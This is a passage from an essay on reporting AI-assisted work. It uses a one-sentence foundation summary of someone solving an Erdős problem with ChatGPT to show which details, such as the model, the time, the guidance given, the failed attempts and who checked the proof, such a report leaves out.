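For the invented job described at the start, this would take only a few sentences. Besides the hours, the developer would say that it was the only attempt, that the agent needed one correction, and that the 20-hour estimate was a guess. They would also give the model, the cost and the faults found in review.

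By comparison, one sentence in Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math's Biggest Conference* (2026) says that a 23-year-old used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem #1196 in just over 80 minutes, after it had been open for 60 years. This is the foundation's summary, and the 23-year-old's own account may well answer more of the questions on the list.

Readers can look up the problem by its number, but they can't tell which model was used, because "ChatGPT" has covered many models of very different strength. The 80 minutes could be the time the model worked, the time the user spent, or both. Readers also can't tell from the sentence how much guidance the user gave, how many other problems the user had tried, or who checked the proof. The 60 years don't show how much effort anyone had put into the problem, so it may be less hard than it sounds.

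If the proof is correct, someone has used ChatGPT to solve an open problem in under an hour and a half. That is remarkable, but someone planning to spend an evening on another Erdős problem would learn more from the database of attempts, in which 98 or 99 out of 100 failed, even though it covers older models.
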